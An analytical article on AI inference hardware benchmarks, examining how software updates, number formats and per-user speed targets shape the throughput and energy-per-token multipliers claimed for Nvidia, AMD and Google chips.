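Kimi K3 is closer to the opposite case. Even in MXFP4, its weights are slightly too large for an eight-GPU B200 server, so running it on B200s means splitting it across servers. Eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory and can run it without a rack-scale system. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, Quilici and colleagues report that the MI355X servers beat the GB300 NVL72 in performance per dollar at total response times of 40 to 60 seconds. The AMD servers ran AMD's own serving program and the rack ran vLLM, so this comparison also depends on software.

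## Software gains and neglected baselines

Between September 2025 and April 2026, the throughput of GB300 NVL72 systems on DeepSeek-R1 rose by up to 2.8x on unchanged hardware. Upgrading from GB200 to GB300 had added only 25% on the same test. The gain between generations can therefore depend more on how old each machine's software is than on its chips. It also depends on how much work engineers have put into running the model on the older chip.

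### How software raises tokens per joule

New software that doubles a machine's token output halves its provisioned energy per token. Metered energy per token usually falls by less, because a busier chip draws more power.

A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. Each kernel usually reads its inputs from memory and writes its results back, and the GPU may sit idle briefly before the next one starts. Engineers can fuse several kernels into one, which keeps intermediate results on the chip and removes some of the pauses. They can also record a series of kernels so the host processor can start them all with one command, as Nvidia did for decode in its MLPerf entries. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, an SGLang update with changes of this kind raised B200 throughput on DeepSeek-R1 from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU at low load.

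Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one read of the weights. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step and keeps those before the first mistake. In multi-token prediction, extra layers of the main model propose the tokens instead. The main model always adds one token of its own. If the draft contains three tokens, and each has an 80% chance of being right when the ones before it are, a step yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 tokens on average.

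In memory-bound decode, speculative decoding nearly triples tokens per joule because checking the draft takes almost no extra time. In compute-bound decode, it wastes energy because the chip does the arithmetic for four tokens but keeps only 2.95 on average. Mixture-of-experts models add overhead, Patel and colleagues point out, because the tokens in a draft may need different experts and the chip has to read the weights of each.

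When users need a fixed speed, the gain can be much larger than the number of tokens per step. For example, a B200 running a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, with 8,000 tokens of context per request, must finish an ordinary step in 10 milliseconds to give each user 100 tokens per second. Reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds, which leaves time to read only seven KV caches. With 2.95 tokens per step, each step can take almost 30 milliseconds, enough for all 83 requests that fit in memory. Total throughput rises about fifteenfold if drafting takes no time. At 50 tokens per second per user, the gain is only 3.2x. In tests by Patel and colleagues, multi-token prediction cut the cost of DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 by a factor of 4.4, from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, with no significant loss of accuracy.

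Scheduling software decides which requests each GPU works on at each step. When GPUs share a model's experts, they must all wait for the slowest one every time they exchange data. In AgentX runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro on SGLang, some GPUs kept starting new prefill work while others waited to decode. Quilici and colleagues report that forcing decode steps between prefill steps raised output throughput by 141% but increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Few live services could accept either wait, so this gain matters mainly for batch jobs.

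Cache-aware routing avoids repeated prefill by sending requests to the GPUs that hold their histories. On eight H200s, giving more weight to cached history and ongoing decode work increased completed output by 8% and cut the 95th-percentile wait for the first token by 43%.

While a session waits for a tool to finish, its cache still occupies HBM, which Nvidia (2026) describes as the most expensive kind of memory in an AI data centre. Offloading copies the cache to the host computer's cheaper memory and reloads it when needed. After vLLM's developers added offloading for DeepSeek V4, output throughput was 82% higher than when the GPUs recomputed session histories that no longer fitted in HBM.

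Software can also raise throughput while ruining the output. In one test of SGLang with prefill and decode on separate GPUs, the model found only 2 of 128 facts planted in a 127,500-token prompt because the software had put cached data in the wrong places. After a fix, it found all 128. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, describe a similar fault in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program. For more than a week, its default settings corrupted DeepSeek V4 Pro's output without causing a crash. Measuring throughput without checking accuracy would not have revealed either fault.

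### Gains on unchanged machines

MLPerf Inference gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison, because its rules fix the model, the accuracy target and the response times. In the server test for DeepSeek-R1, requests arrive over time, replies must start within 2 seconds, and 99% of tokens must arrive at 12.5 tokens per second per user or faster. The offline test has no response-time limits. Nvidia lists GB300 results from MLPerf versions 5.1 (September 2025) and 6.0 (April 2026).

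In version 5.1, the GB300's throughput in the server test was only half its offline throughput. By version 6.0 it was 82%, so much of the gain came from losing less throughput to the time limits. Nvidia credits faster and fused kernels, and software that spreads prompts more evenly among the GPUs. The cloud company Nebius, not Nvidia, submitted the improved server result. Nvidia mentions multi-token prediction only for a new test with faster responses, so the GB300 probably achieved the 2.8x gain without it.

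The table sets these results beside other measurements on fixed hardware.

| Machine and model | Period | Before and after | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, server | 6 months | 2,907 to 8,064 tokens/s per GPU | 2.8x | Nvidia |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, offline | 6 months | 5,842 to 9,821 tokens/s per GPU | 1.7x | Nvidia |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, server | 6 months | 170 to 259 tokens/s per GPU | 1.5x | Nvidia |
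| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 6 months | 224 to 271 tokens/s per GPU | 1.2x | Nvidia |
| B200, gpt-oss 120B at 100 tokens/s per user | 2 months | $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens | 5x | Nvidia |
| B200, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens/s per user | 6 weeks | 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens/s per megawatt | 1.7x | Shan and colleagues |
| MI355X, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 days | 20 to 2,256 tokens/s per GPU | 110x | SemiAnalysis |
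| H200, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | no change | 1x | Patel and colleagues |

Shan and colleagues count a constant 2.17 kilowatts of provisioned power per GPU, so the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B200 means that provisioned energy fell from 3.3 to about 2 joules per token.

The 110x gain mostly reflects a poor starting point. When DeepSeek released the model, AMD's software ran much of it on slow general-purpose code, and each user received about two tokens per second. AMD's engineers replaced that code with optimized kernels and switched the model's experts from FP8 to FP4. The H200's result, by contrast, was flat, which Patel and colleagues attribute to software that was already close to the chip's theoretical peak for that workload.

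Nvidia's fivefold gain on gpt-oss 120B came in two steps, both measured at 100 tokens per second per user. A B200 produced about 6,000 tokens per second at the model's launch in August 2025 and about 10,000 in the published InferenceMAX results. Nvidia then reached 30,000 in its own tests, with speculative decoding, a new layout across GPUs and more simultaneous requests than the benchmark's maximum of 64. Some of the threefold gain in the second step may therefore come from allowing more requests rather than from better code.

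Nvidia's larger software claims usually concern a model's first weeks. *NVIDIA Slashes DeepSeek v4 Token Costs By Up To 5x* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a fivefold cut in the month after that model's launch. Shan and colleagues, however, report that the B200 gained only 1.7x per megawatt in the first six weeks, at the one speed they give. Tuning seems to remain worthwhile after that, since Nvidia (2026) was still advertising in December 2026 that tuning its packaged serving software could double throughput for open models.

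### When one ratio contains both gains

Nvidia's version 5.1 results cover both the GB200 and an H200 server, so readers can calculate how much using software from different dates distorts a hardware comparison. MLCommons did not verify the H200 figures.

| System | Offline, tokens/s per GPU | Server, tokens/s per GPU | Gain over H200, offline | Gain over H200, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, September 2025 | 1,253 | 556 | 1x | 1x |
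| GB200 NVL72, September 2025 | 4,024 | 2,327 | 3.2x | 4.2x |
| GB300 NVL72, September 2025 | 5,842 | 2,907 | 4.7x | 5.2x |
| GB300 NVL72, April 2026 | 9,821 | 8,064 | 7.8x | 14.5x |

With software of the same date, the GB300 produced 5.2 times as many tokens per GPU as the H200 in the server test. Comparing the GB300's April result with the H200's September result raises the ratio to 14.5x, because it includes a further 2.8x gain from half a year of software improvements. Per rated watt, the two ratios are 2.6x and 7.3x, since the GB300's GPU has twice the H200's power rating. Software makes up a larger share of the apparent gain from GB200 to GB300, which rises from 1.25x to 3.5x when the software dates differ in the same way.

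The 5.2x is not purely a hardware gain either. Nvidia's Blackwell entries used 4-bit weights and ran across a whole rack, and Nvidia had good reason to tune them more heavily than an unofficial H200 run. The H200's best achievable result in September 2025 was probably higher than 556, but it is hard to say by how much.

CoreWeave's tenfold gain for Vera Rubin over the GB200 has this problem, because its GB200 results date from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues repeated the comparison with results from July 2026. Rubin's lead over the GB300 per megawatt was nearly 2x at moderate speeds, about 4x at 200 tokens per second per user, and 5.4x at 300, where the GB300 could serve almost no users.

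In their cost estimates for 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin was 5 times cheaper per token than the GB200 of 2025 but only 3 times cheaper than the GB200 of July 2026, so a year of software improvements had made the GB200 about 1.7 times cheaper to run. At 150 tokens per second per user, the speed in CoreWeave's headline, the same calculation gives a software gain of 2.7x to 5.3x. This agrees with the fourfold gain in GB200 performance per watt that Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*.

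Ibarra and colleagues prefer baselines of the same date, but they concede that comparing two chips soon after their releases is partly fair, because Rubin's software is new and will improve, as Koparkar also promises. Such a comparison probably still overstates Rubin's gain somewhat, because Blackwell's early software was less mature than Rubin's. Hopper's kernels do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them in 2024 and 2025, whereas Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels from the first day. Rubin may therefore have less basic work left to do than Blackwell had at the same age, although some of its new features, such as sparse attention, still lack tuned kernels.

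### The same software on both chips

In May 2026, SemiAnalysis tested an H200 and a B200 server with the same version of SGLang and the same speculative decoding, and published the results in *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*. GLM-5 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. The cost figures below are for 80 tokens per second per user. The other two columns are calculated from these figures, SemiAnalysis' hourly costs and the chips' rated power.

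| Configuration | Cost per million tokens | Throughput per GPU | Throughput per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, FP8 | $1.06 | 1x | 1x |
| B200, FP8 | $0.87 | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| B200, NVFP4 | $0.29 | 5.1x | 3.5x |

With the same number format on both chips, the B200's gain of 1.2x per rated watt almost exactly matches its advantage in memory bandwidth per watt. Switching to NVFP4 multiplies that gain by another factor of 3. Narrower numbers account for only part of this, since they reduce the bytes to read by a factor of at most 1.8 and double the peak arithmetic rate. The rest must come from kernels that suit the format better and from fitting the model on four GPUs instead of eight.

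A similar test with MiniMax-M2.5 found a larger hardware effect. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5* reports that, with the same version of vLLM on both chips, the B200 produced 8.2 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at 110 tokens per second per user. Changing the chip contributed 2.94x, and changing the format from FP8 to NVFP4 contributed 2.77x. The H100 has less memory and bandwidth than the H200, which probably accounts for some of the difference from the GLM-5 result. SemiAnalysis attributes the format's share partly to a vLLM update that let this model use a faster Blackwell kernel, so that share also includes a software gain.

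SemiAnalysis compared the two generations using 4-bit weights on both. For Kimi K2.5, a Blackwell B200 with NVFP4 was 2.7 to 3 times cheaper per token than a Hopper H200 with INT4, a 4-bit integer format, and 2.5 to 2.7 times cheaper than the same B200 with INT4. When both chips used INT4, the B200 was therefore only about 10% cheaper. Storing weights in 4 bits did not bring Hopper close to Blackwell here, which weakens the objection that Nvidia's comparisons are unfair because they use FP4 only on the newer chip. But Blackwell's large advantage appeared only when it ran a format for which it has both circuits and well-tuned kernels.

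### Is the old chip getting a fair test?

The same software version can be better optimized for one chip than another, because it contains different kernels for each. For example, Hopper needs its own kernels for Kimi K3 and layouts tuned for groups of 32 GPUs, but neither existed when SemiAnalysis ran the model on AgentX in August 2026. SemiAnalysis concluded that a generation gap on a chart is "partly a generation gap in engineering attention", and noted that Hopper had served DeepSeek-R1 well because engineers kept working on it.

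Even with perfectly tuned software, Hopper's hardware would limit it on Kimi K3, because the weights do not fit in one eight-GPU server. It would have to either communicate over the slower network between servers at every step or pass each token through the servers in turn. Nobody has written good kernels for this case, so it is unknown how much of the measured gap they could close.

The H200 does better on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Quilici and colleagues found it competitive per dollar with the B200 and the MI355X on SGLang when few sessions ran at once. It fell behind at high throughput because it ran out of HBM, and reloading caches from the host's memory made the waits unreasonably long. Tuning can ease this hardware limit but not remove it.

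One reply to complaints about untuned baselines is that buyers run the software that exists. If no one has tuned Hopper for Kimi K3, an operator with Hopper servers will get the poor result, and a comparison with a hypothetical well-tuned Hopper would mislead them. Makers also have little reason to keep tuning chips they no longer want to sell, so the gap may never close. This reply seems right for someone choosing hardware for a new model, who needs to know what output is available now.

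The same reply rules out outdated baselines such as CoreWeave's, because owners of older machines can install current software too. It does not support conclusions about the chips themselves. A forecast that assumes Rubin's chips are ten times as efficient as Blackwell's would count a year of software work on Blackwell as a hardware gain.

Makers also still do some tuning for old chips. Nvidia's *GLM-5.3/5.2*, a deployment guide for two recent models, includes H200 configurations with cache-aware routing and speculative decoding, though these support contexts of up to 250,000 tokens, compared with 500,000 for the B200 configurations. vLLM developers added Hopper support for DeepSeek V4 within weeks of the model's release. Routing and scheduling improvements help every chip, as the 8% gain on H200s shows. The neglect is mostly in kernels, which engineers must write for each combination of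 chip and model.

### AMD against Nvidia

Software differences affect comparisons between makers even more than comparisons between generations. The MI355X and B300 have the same rated power and FP8 peak, yet the measured ratio between them ranges from near parity to more than 20x.

AMD's and Nvidia's chips are closest on older or smaller models in eight-GPU servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports AMD's per-chip comparisons from MLPerf Inference v6.0. On Llama 2 70B, the MI355X achieved 97% to 119% of the B200's throughput and 92% to 104% of the B300's. On gpt-oss 120B, it beat the B200 by 11% to 15% but reached 82% to 91% of the B300's throughput. Because the MI355X's power rating is 40% higher than the B200's, it delivered less throughput per rated watt than the B200 in all of these tests. AMD submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1, the model on which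 Nvidia's results were strongest.

On Qwen3.5 397B, by contrast, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia more than 20 times ahead at 90 tokens per second per user when both systems ran SGLang. Nvidia's system was a GB300 rack, so its network may have helped, but a gap this large between chips with similar peak performance must come mostly from software.

Patel and colleagues had identified one cause in February 2026. AMD's versions of FP4, separate prefill and wide expert parallelism each worked reasonably well alone but poorly together, and large operators use all three at once. Another cause was a missing function for copying many small pieces of memory in one batch, which made offloading slow on AMD's chips. None of AMD's best configurations for MiniMax M3 used offloading, while all of Nvidia's did above 20 simultaneous sessions.

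The ranking of chips can also change within days. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the MI355X on SGLang matched the B200 on vLLM in performance per dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured by total response time, until 21 August 2026, when a vLLM update moved the B200 ahead. The B200 was already ahead when it ran SGLang, so the apparent tie depended on which software SemiAnalysis paired with each chip.

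In a later listing in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, the MI355X cost 138% more per token on this model than the B200. The B300 cost 47% more and the GB300 NVL72 54% more, although both are newer Nvidia systems with more memory. The B200 and B300 results came from different serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. When Quilici and colleagues ran vLLM on both, the two chips cost about the same per token.

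AMD's strongest results often come from ATOM, its own serving program. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, an MI355X running ATOM beat a B200 running vLLM in total response time, but not one running SGLang. Quilici and colleagues say that most AI labs do not want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features they need. An operator who depends on vLLM would have to wait for AMD to add ATOM's improvements to it.

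## How the responsiveness target changes the multiplier

Even with equally good software, the ratio between two machines depends on how quickly each user's reply has to arrive. In a September 2026 industry benchmark, Rubin's lead over GB300 on one model was 1.8x per GPU with no time limit and 3.7x with a 1.5-second limit. The claims of 10x and 30x for Rubin also depend on the speed at which Nvidia and its partners compared the machines.

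### Two invented curves

The formula for memory-bound decode predicts the shape of a throughput-interactivity curve. Each step takes (W + B × K) / M seconds, where W is the size of the weights, K the KV cache of one request, B the batch size and M the memory bandwidth. Without speculative decoding, each user receives one token per step, so the speed per user is s = M / (W + B × K). Solving for B and multiplying by s gives the total throughput:

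throughput = B × s = (M − W × s) / K

Throughput falls linearly as speed rises and reaches zero at M / W, where reading the weights takes all the available time.

Suppose an old machine reads 10 terabytes per second and a new one reads 20, at the same power. The model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, each request's cache takes up 1 gigabyte, and both machines have enough memory for any batch.

| Tokens/s per user | Requests, old | Tokens/s, old | Requests, new | Tokens/s, new | Ratio |
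|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 9,000 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 2.1x |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 300 | 15,000 | 3x |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 150 | 12,000 | 6x |
| 90 | 11 | 1,000 | 122 | 11,000 | 11x |
| 95 | 5 | 500 | 111 | 10,500 | 21x |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 102 | 10,100 | 101x |
| 110 | none | none | 82 | 9,000 | undefined |

The new machine has only twice the bandwidth of the old one, and its output falls by about half as the target rises from 10 to 99 tokens per second per user. The ratio rises to 101x because the old machine's output falls almost to zero.

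If the new machine has r times the old one's bandwidth, and the required speed is a fraction x of the old one's top speed, the per-GPU ratio is (r − x) / (1 − x). This ratio grows without limit as x approaches 1. Real machines can't serve less than one request, so the last ratio on a real curve is large but finite. Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of GB300, so the formula gives 4.6x per GPU at half of GB300's top speed, 10x at 80% and about 30x at 94%.

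The same two curves also give much smaller multipliers. At 90 tokens per second per user, the old machine serves 11 requests and produces 1,000 tokens per second, while the new machine can produce 11 times as many tokens at that speed. If the new machine produces the same 1,000 tokens per second, each user gets 190 tokens per second, or 2.1 times the speed. If it serves the same 11 requests, both the speed and the total output exactly double. In this example, the multiplier at equal batch size is always the bandwidth ratio, but at equal speed it can be any number above that ratio.

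In practice, arithmetic and memory capacity limit the batch size at low speeds, while fixed delays matter more than bandwidth at very high speeds. SemiAnalysis calculates that the bandwidth of an eight-GPU B200 server would let GLM-5 generate up to 3,047 tokens per second for a single user. On requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the fastest conventional result in its data was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 NVL72. Starting and synchronising thousands of small kernels takes up much of the extra time, and memory takes as long to respond as in earlier generations.

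Better software can therefore extend the old machine's curve and shrink a very large ratio. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode stage into one continuously running kernel, reached 340 tokens per second per user on eight B200s, which are older than the GB300. It serves only one request at a time, which lowers throughput per GPU. SemiAnalysis measured a total of 160 tokens per second per GPU, against about 240 for the GB300 at 154 tokens per second per user. Still, a chart that ended at 181 tokens per second per user would have wrongly implied that Blackwell could not reach 200.

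### The effect under fixed rules

MLPerf Inference v6.1, from September 2026, shows the effect with the same accuracy target at every speed. It has an interactive test with strict time limits, in addition to the offline and server tests. The table divides the totals in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* by the number of GPUs. Results for Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, are in queries per second instead of tokens per second.

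| Model and test | Time limit | Rubin, total ÷ GPUs | GB300, total ÷ GPUs | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | none | 1,183,327 ÷ 72 = 16,435 | 2,705,130 ÷ 288 = 9,393 | 1.75x |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 s to first token, then 80 ms per token | 1,175,890 ÷ 72 = 16,332 | 2,028,030 ÷ 288 = 7,042 | 2.3x |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s to first token, then 15 ms per token | 652,750 ÷ 72 = 9,066 | 260,098 ÷ 72 = 3,612 | 2.5x |
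| Qwen3-VL, offline | none | 2,393 ÷ 72 = 33.2 | 1,305 ÷ 72 = 18.1 | 1.8x |
| Qwen3-VL, server | 12 s | 2,323 ÷ 72 = 32.3 | 1,210 ÷ 72 = 16.8 | 1.9x |
| Qwen3-VL, interactive | 1.5 s | 1,307 ÷ 72 = 18.2 | 349 ÷ 72 = 4.8 | 3.7x |

The Rubin results are previews, a category for systems not yet generally available. For DeepSeek-R1, the GB300 offline and server entries used four racks, while the Rubin entries used one. Comparing throughput per GPU is fair here because Nvidia reports that throughput on four GB300 racks reached 99% of perfect scaling.

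Rubin loses less throughput than GB300 as response-time limits tighten. On DeepSeek-R1, Rubin kept 99% of its offline throughput in the server test and 55% in the interactive test, while GB300 kept 75% and 38%. The server test requires only 12.5 tokens per second per user, so GB300's 25% loss there suggests that better scheduling could still improve its throughput.

In April, GB300 had reached 8,064 tokens per second per GPU in the same server test, 15% more than in September, and 9,821 offline. Compared with those results, Rubin's gain is 2.0x in the server test and 1.7x offline. Some of the increase from 1.75x to 2.3x therefore comes from GB300's low September result in the server test.

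Rubin's rated power is also 1.64 times that of the chip in GB300 at its higher power setting, and 1.29 times at its lower one. Per rated watt, the DeepSeek-R1 gains therefore range from 1.1x offline to 1.5x interactive at the higher setting, and from 1.4x to 2.0x at the lower one. The largest gain in the table, 3.7x, falls to 2.3x per rated watt at the higher setting and 2.9x at the lower one.

Comparing Rubin with a different Blackwell machine changes the result much more in the strict interactive test than in the offline one. Rubin processed 2.0 times as many Qwen3-VL queries per GPU as an eight-GPU B300 server in the offline test, and 11 times as many in the interactive test. The B300 and GB300 have nearly the same GPU, but different companies submitted their results, so the B300 server may also have had less tuning.

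A stricter target doesn't always favour the newer machine. GB300's lead over GB200 on gpt-oss 120B was 1.31x offline, 1.29x in the server test and only 1.07x in the interactive test. Both chips read memory at the same rate. GB300's advantages are more memory and faster FP4 arithmetic, which matter most with large batches. In the formula, r is 1 for this pair, so the ratio stays at 1 to the end of the curve. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found the largest gap between the two machines, 2.83x, at only 27 tokens per second per user. GB300's extra memory allowed a layout across more GPUs that didn't fit on GB200.

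### The tenfold gain at 150 tokens per second

CoreWeave's tenfold gain for Rubin over GB200 on DeepSeek-R1 applies at about 150 tokens per second per user. Using CoreWeave's 2025 baseline, Ibarra and colleagues put the gain at under 3x at low speeds and about 6x at 200 tokens per second. The gain probably peaks near 150 because the 2025 software lacked a good configuration for speeds in that range, which would also explain why a year of software work helped GB200 so much there. GB200's top speed cannot explain the peak, because the gain falls again by 200.

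Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the premium "fast mode" of current frontier models, which puts fast mode at about 100. At that speed, Rubin's lead over an up-to-date GB300 was only about 2x per megawatt. The lead was narrowing beyond 200 tokens per second, but it rose to 5.4x at 300 only because GB300 had reached the last usable point on its curve. At 350 tokens per second, neither Blackwell rack could serve the model, while Rubin produced 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt.

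Energy per token also rises with speed on Rubin. At 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt, but at 300 it produced only 96,446, so energy per token rose from 1.25 to 10.4 joules. GB200 in 2025 used 12.5 joules per token at 150 tokens per second per user, ten times as much as Rubin at that speed. An operator who replaced GB200 with Rubin and doubled the speed for every user would save only 17% of the energy per token.

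This test had other limitations, some of which may have made Rubin's advantage look smaller. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack with no network to other racks, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified its results. They expect Rubin's larger and faster memory to help more on newer models with trillions of parameters and on long agent sessions than on DeepSeek-R1 with fixed prompts.

Some press coverage got the units wrong. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Rubin produced 800,000 tokens per second and GB200 80,000, both "at the same 150MW". The article's own chart labels these figures as tokens per second per megawatt, and the 150 was almost certainly the speed per user.

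Other results for this model confirm that the article's text is wrong. A single Rubin rack produced 1,183,327 tokens per second in the offline MLPerf test, more than the article gives for the whole 150-megawatt site. In an earlier version of MLPerf Endpoints, CoreWeave sustained 441,740 output tokens per second on 68 GB200 GPUs with 16,384 simultaneous requests, over five times the 80,000 the article gives for a whole GB200 site. Those tests ran at lower speeds per user, but that cannot account for the difference. At an assumed 150 kilowatts per rack, 150 megawatts would supply 1,000 GB200 racks, so the article's figure implies 80 tokens per second per rack, about half of what a single user was supposed to receive. The error doesn't affect the ratio of ten, but anyone who calculated energy per token from the text would get a result 150 times too high.

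### AgentX and the claim of 30x

For AgentX, Quilici and colleagues recorded their own firm's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They anonymised the text but kept the pattern of repeated history, which determines how much work a cache can save. Agents in these sessions sometimes start sub-agents, which are short-lived helpers with their own fresh context. These sub-agents suddenly add prefill work that no cache can avoid.

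Request lengths varied widely in the DeepSeek V4 runs. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, but the longest 1% of inputs exceeded 675,000 tokens and the longest 1% of outputs exceeded 8,600. A system may therefore stream tokens quickly but take a long time to start some replies.

A multiplier at equal interactivity can hide a longer wait for the first token on the newer machine. Quilici and colleagues compared a GB200 configuration with a GB300 one and found them much closer in tokens per second per user than in time to first token, because GB300 was serving more sessions and received larger bursts from sub-agents. They write that, on Qwen3.5, Nvidia had tuned too heavily for streaming speed at the expense of the initial wait.

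In August, Nvidia claimed up to 30x per megawatt over GB300 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on this workload, at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia made the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. Koparkar notes that the results did not reflect the Vera processors' speed in running an agent's tools, which could show a further benefit from the new system.

A 30x gain per megawatt would be about 49x per GPU if provisioned power rose in line with the chips' ratings. In the simple model, GB300 would have to be at 96% of its top speed to produce that ratio. It may not have been quite that close to its limit, since Nvidia reports that GB300 reached about 215 tokens per second per user in AgentX on the larger Kimi K3. Tuning and better cache handling, which the simple model leaves out, may also have helped Rubin's larger batches. Either way, the chips' specifications suggest a far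 smaller gain at moderate speeds.

By November, SemiAnalysis had Rubin on its InferenceX benchmark, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), but this does not confirm the 30x figure. Koparkar wrote later that month that Rubin leads on AgentX, but did not repeat the figure. The 30x is therefore best treated as Nvidia's own measurement at one favourable speed.

A different AgentX comparison gave a smaller gain. vLLM (2026), in a post written jointly with Nvidia and two other companies, reported that Rubin had 7.8x the throughput per GPU of GB200 at equal interactivity. Given the chips' power ratings, that is 4.1x per watt, or 5.2x if Rubin runs at its lower power setting. GB200 is older and generally weaker than GB300, so the gain over it should be larger. The difference between 7.8x and 30x must come from the speed, the software, the model or some combination.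 vLLM describes its result as early and expects further improvement, since it has tuned only some of its kernels for the new chip.

The workload also changes the Blackwell-over-Hopper multiplier. According to Nvidia, GB300 produces up to 40 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 on fixed-length requests to DeepSeek-R1. In AgentX, the figure is 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 80 times with Kimi K3. The gain is larger when a model barely fits on the old system, but longer and more realistic sessions do not necessarily increase it.

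AgentX first included Google's chips in November 2026. On GLM-5.2 in FP8, Shan and colleagues found that TPUv7 delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and MI355X at speeds from 60 to 300 tokens per second per user. The Nvidia chips still did better when they used NVFP4, though with some loss of accuracy. These ratios also depend on the speed and the baseline chip, but they vary much less than Nvidia's claims for its own successive generations.

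### One request per GPU

MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, published in November 2026, is the most detailed public record of a large Rubin gain. Nvidia shows that the median context in the benchmark's agent sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark compares the agents' tool calls with reference answers, and separate runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, check that faster serving has not made the model worse.

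The Kimi K3 runs had to average at least 50 tokens per second per user, counting the wait before the first token. A 444-token reply that started after 4.7 seconds would have to stream at about 106 tokens per second to reach that average. Only GB300's result has passed verification, while Rubin's is provisional.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67x |
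| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 | 21x |
| Requests per GPU | 32 | 1 | 32x |
| End-to-end speed per user | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s | 0.90x |
| 90th-percentile time to first token | 4.7 s | 2.3 s | 2.0x |
| Total throughput | 41,414 tokens/s | 2,210 tokens/s | 19x |
| Throughput per GPU | 1,294 tokens/s | 46 tokens/s | 28x |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 1.7x |
| Throughput per kilowatt | 410 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s | 11x |

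Rubin's 28x lead per GPU comes entirely from serving 32 times as many requests per GPU, since each Rubin user received tokens slightly more slowly. GB300 had only one request for each of its 48 GPUs. A batch could contain more than one request, because several GPUs have to share one copy of such a large model, but few requests shared each read of the weights, so GB300 was running where it is least efficient.

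The benchmark's plotting method may also favour the newer machine. MLCommons (2026) explains that it plots results as steps and does not interpolate between measured points, because performance changes too irregularly for reliable estimates. GB300's value at 50 tokens per second therefore comes from a run at 56.2, and it could probably have served more requests at exactly 50.

If GB300 could have served 96 requests at that responsiveness target instead of 48, using the same power, Rubin's lead per kilowatt would have been 6.3x instead of 11x. With 192 requests, it would have been 3.1x. Both of these lower leads are calculated, and the published run doesn't show that GB300 could serve either number of requests. But they show how much the 11x figure depends on the small number of requests GB300 served.

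For all three models in the benchmark (Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), Nvidia reports 5 to 10 times the throughput per kilowatt, and 3 to 5 times the end-to-end speed when both systems serve the same number of requests. With the number of requests fixed, total throughput rises about as much as the speed of each request, so Rubin's total throughput should also be 3 to 5 times as high in that comparison. This is much closer to the 2.8x difference in bandwidth than to the 28x gain per GPU at equal speed.

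The AgentX results in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* probably aren't directly comparable with the other points on the Blackwell curve. They include 4,579 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second per user, about 100 times GB300's 46 in MLPerf Endpoints. The gap is so large that the AgentX number almost certainly includes input tokens. With AgentX's median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, 4,579 would correspond to about 14 generated tokens per second per GPU. The actual number is probably higher because some replies are much longer than the median, so the two results may be fairly close.

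Speed in tokens per second does not predict the multiplier on its own. Rubin's lead per unit of power was 11x at 50 tokens per second with Kimi K3, but only about 2x at 100 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1. GB300 can easily run DeepSeek-R1, the smaller model, at 100 tokens per second, but it is near its limit running long Kimi K3 sessions at 50. The multiplier depends on how close the older system is to its limit, which changes with the model, context length and software.

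### Counting agents per megawatt

The AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, instead measures how many agents a system can support at once while meeting set targets for the initial wait and output speed. The targets come from response times the firm observes in commercial services, so chip makers can't choose the speed that gives the most impressive ratio. The agents work through recorded coding sessions with tool calls, as in AgentX.

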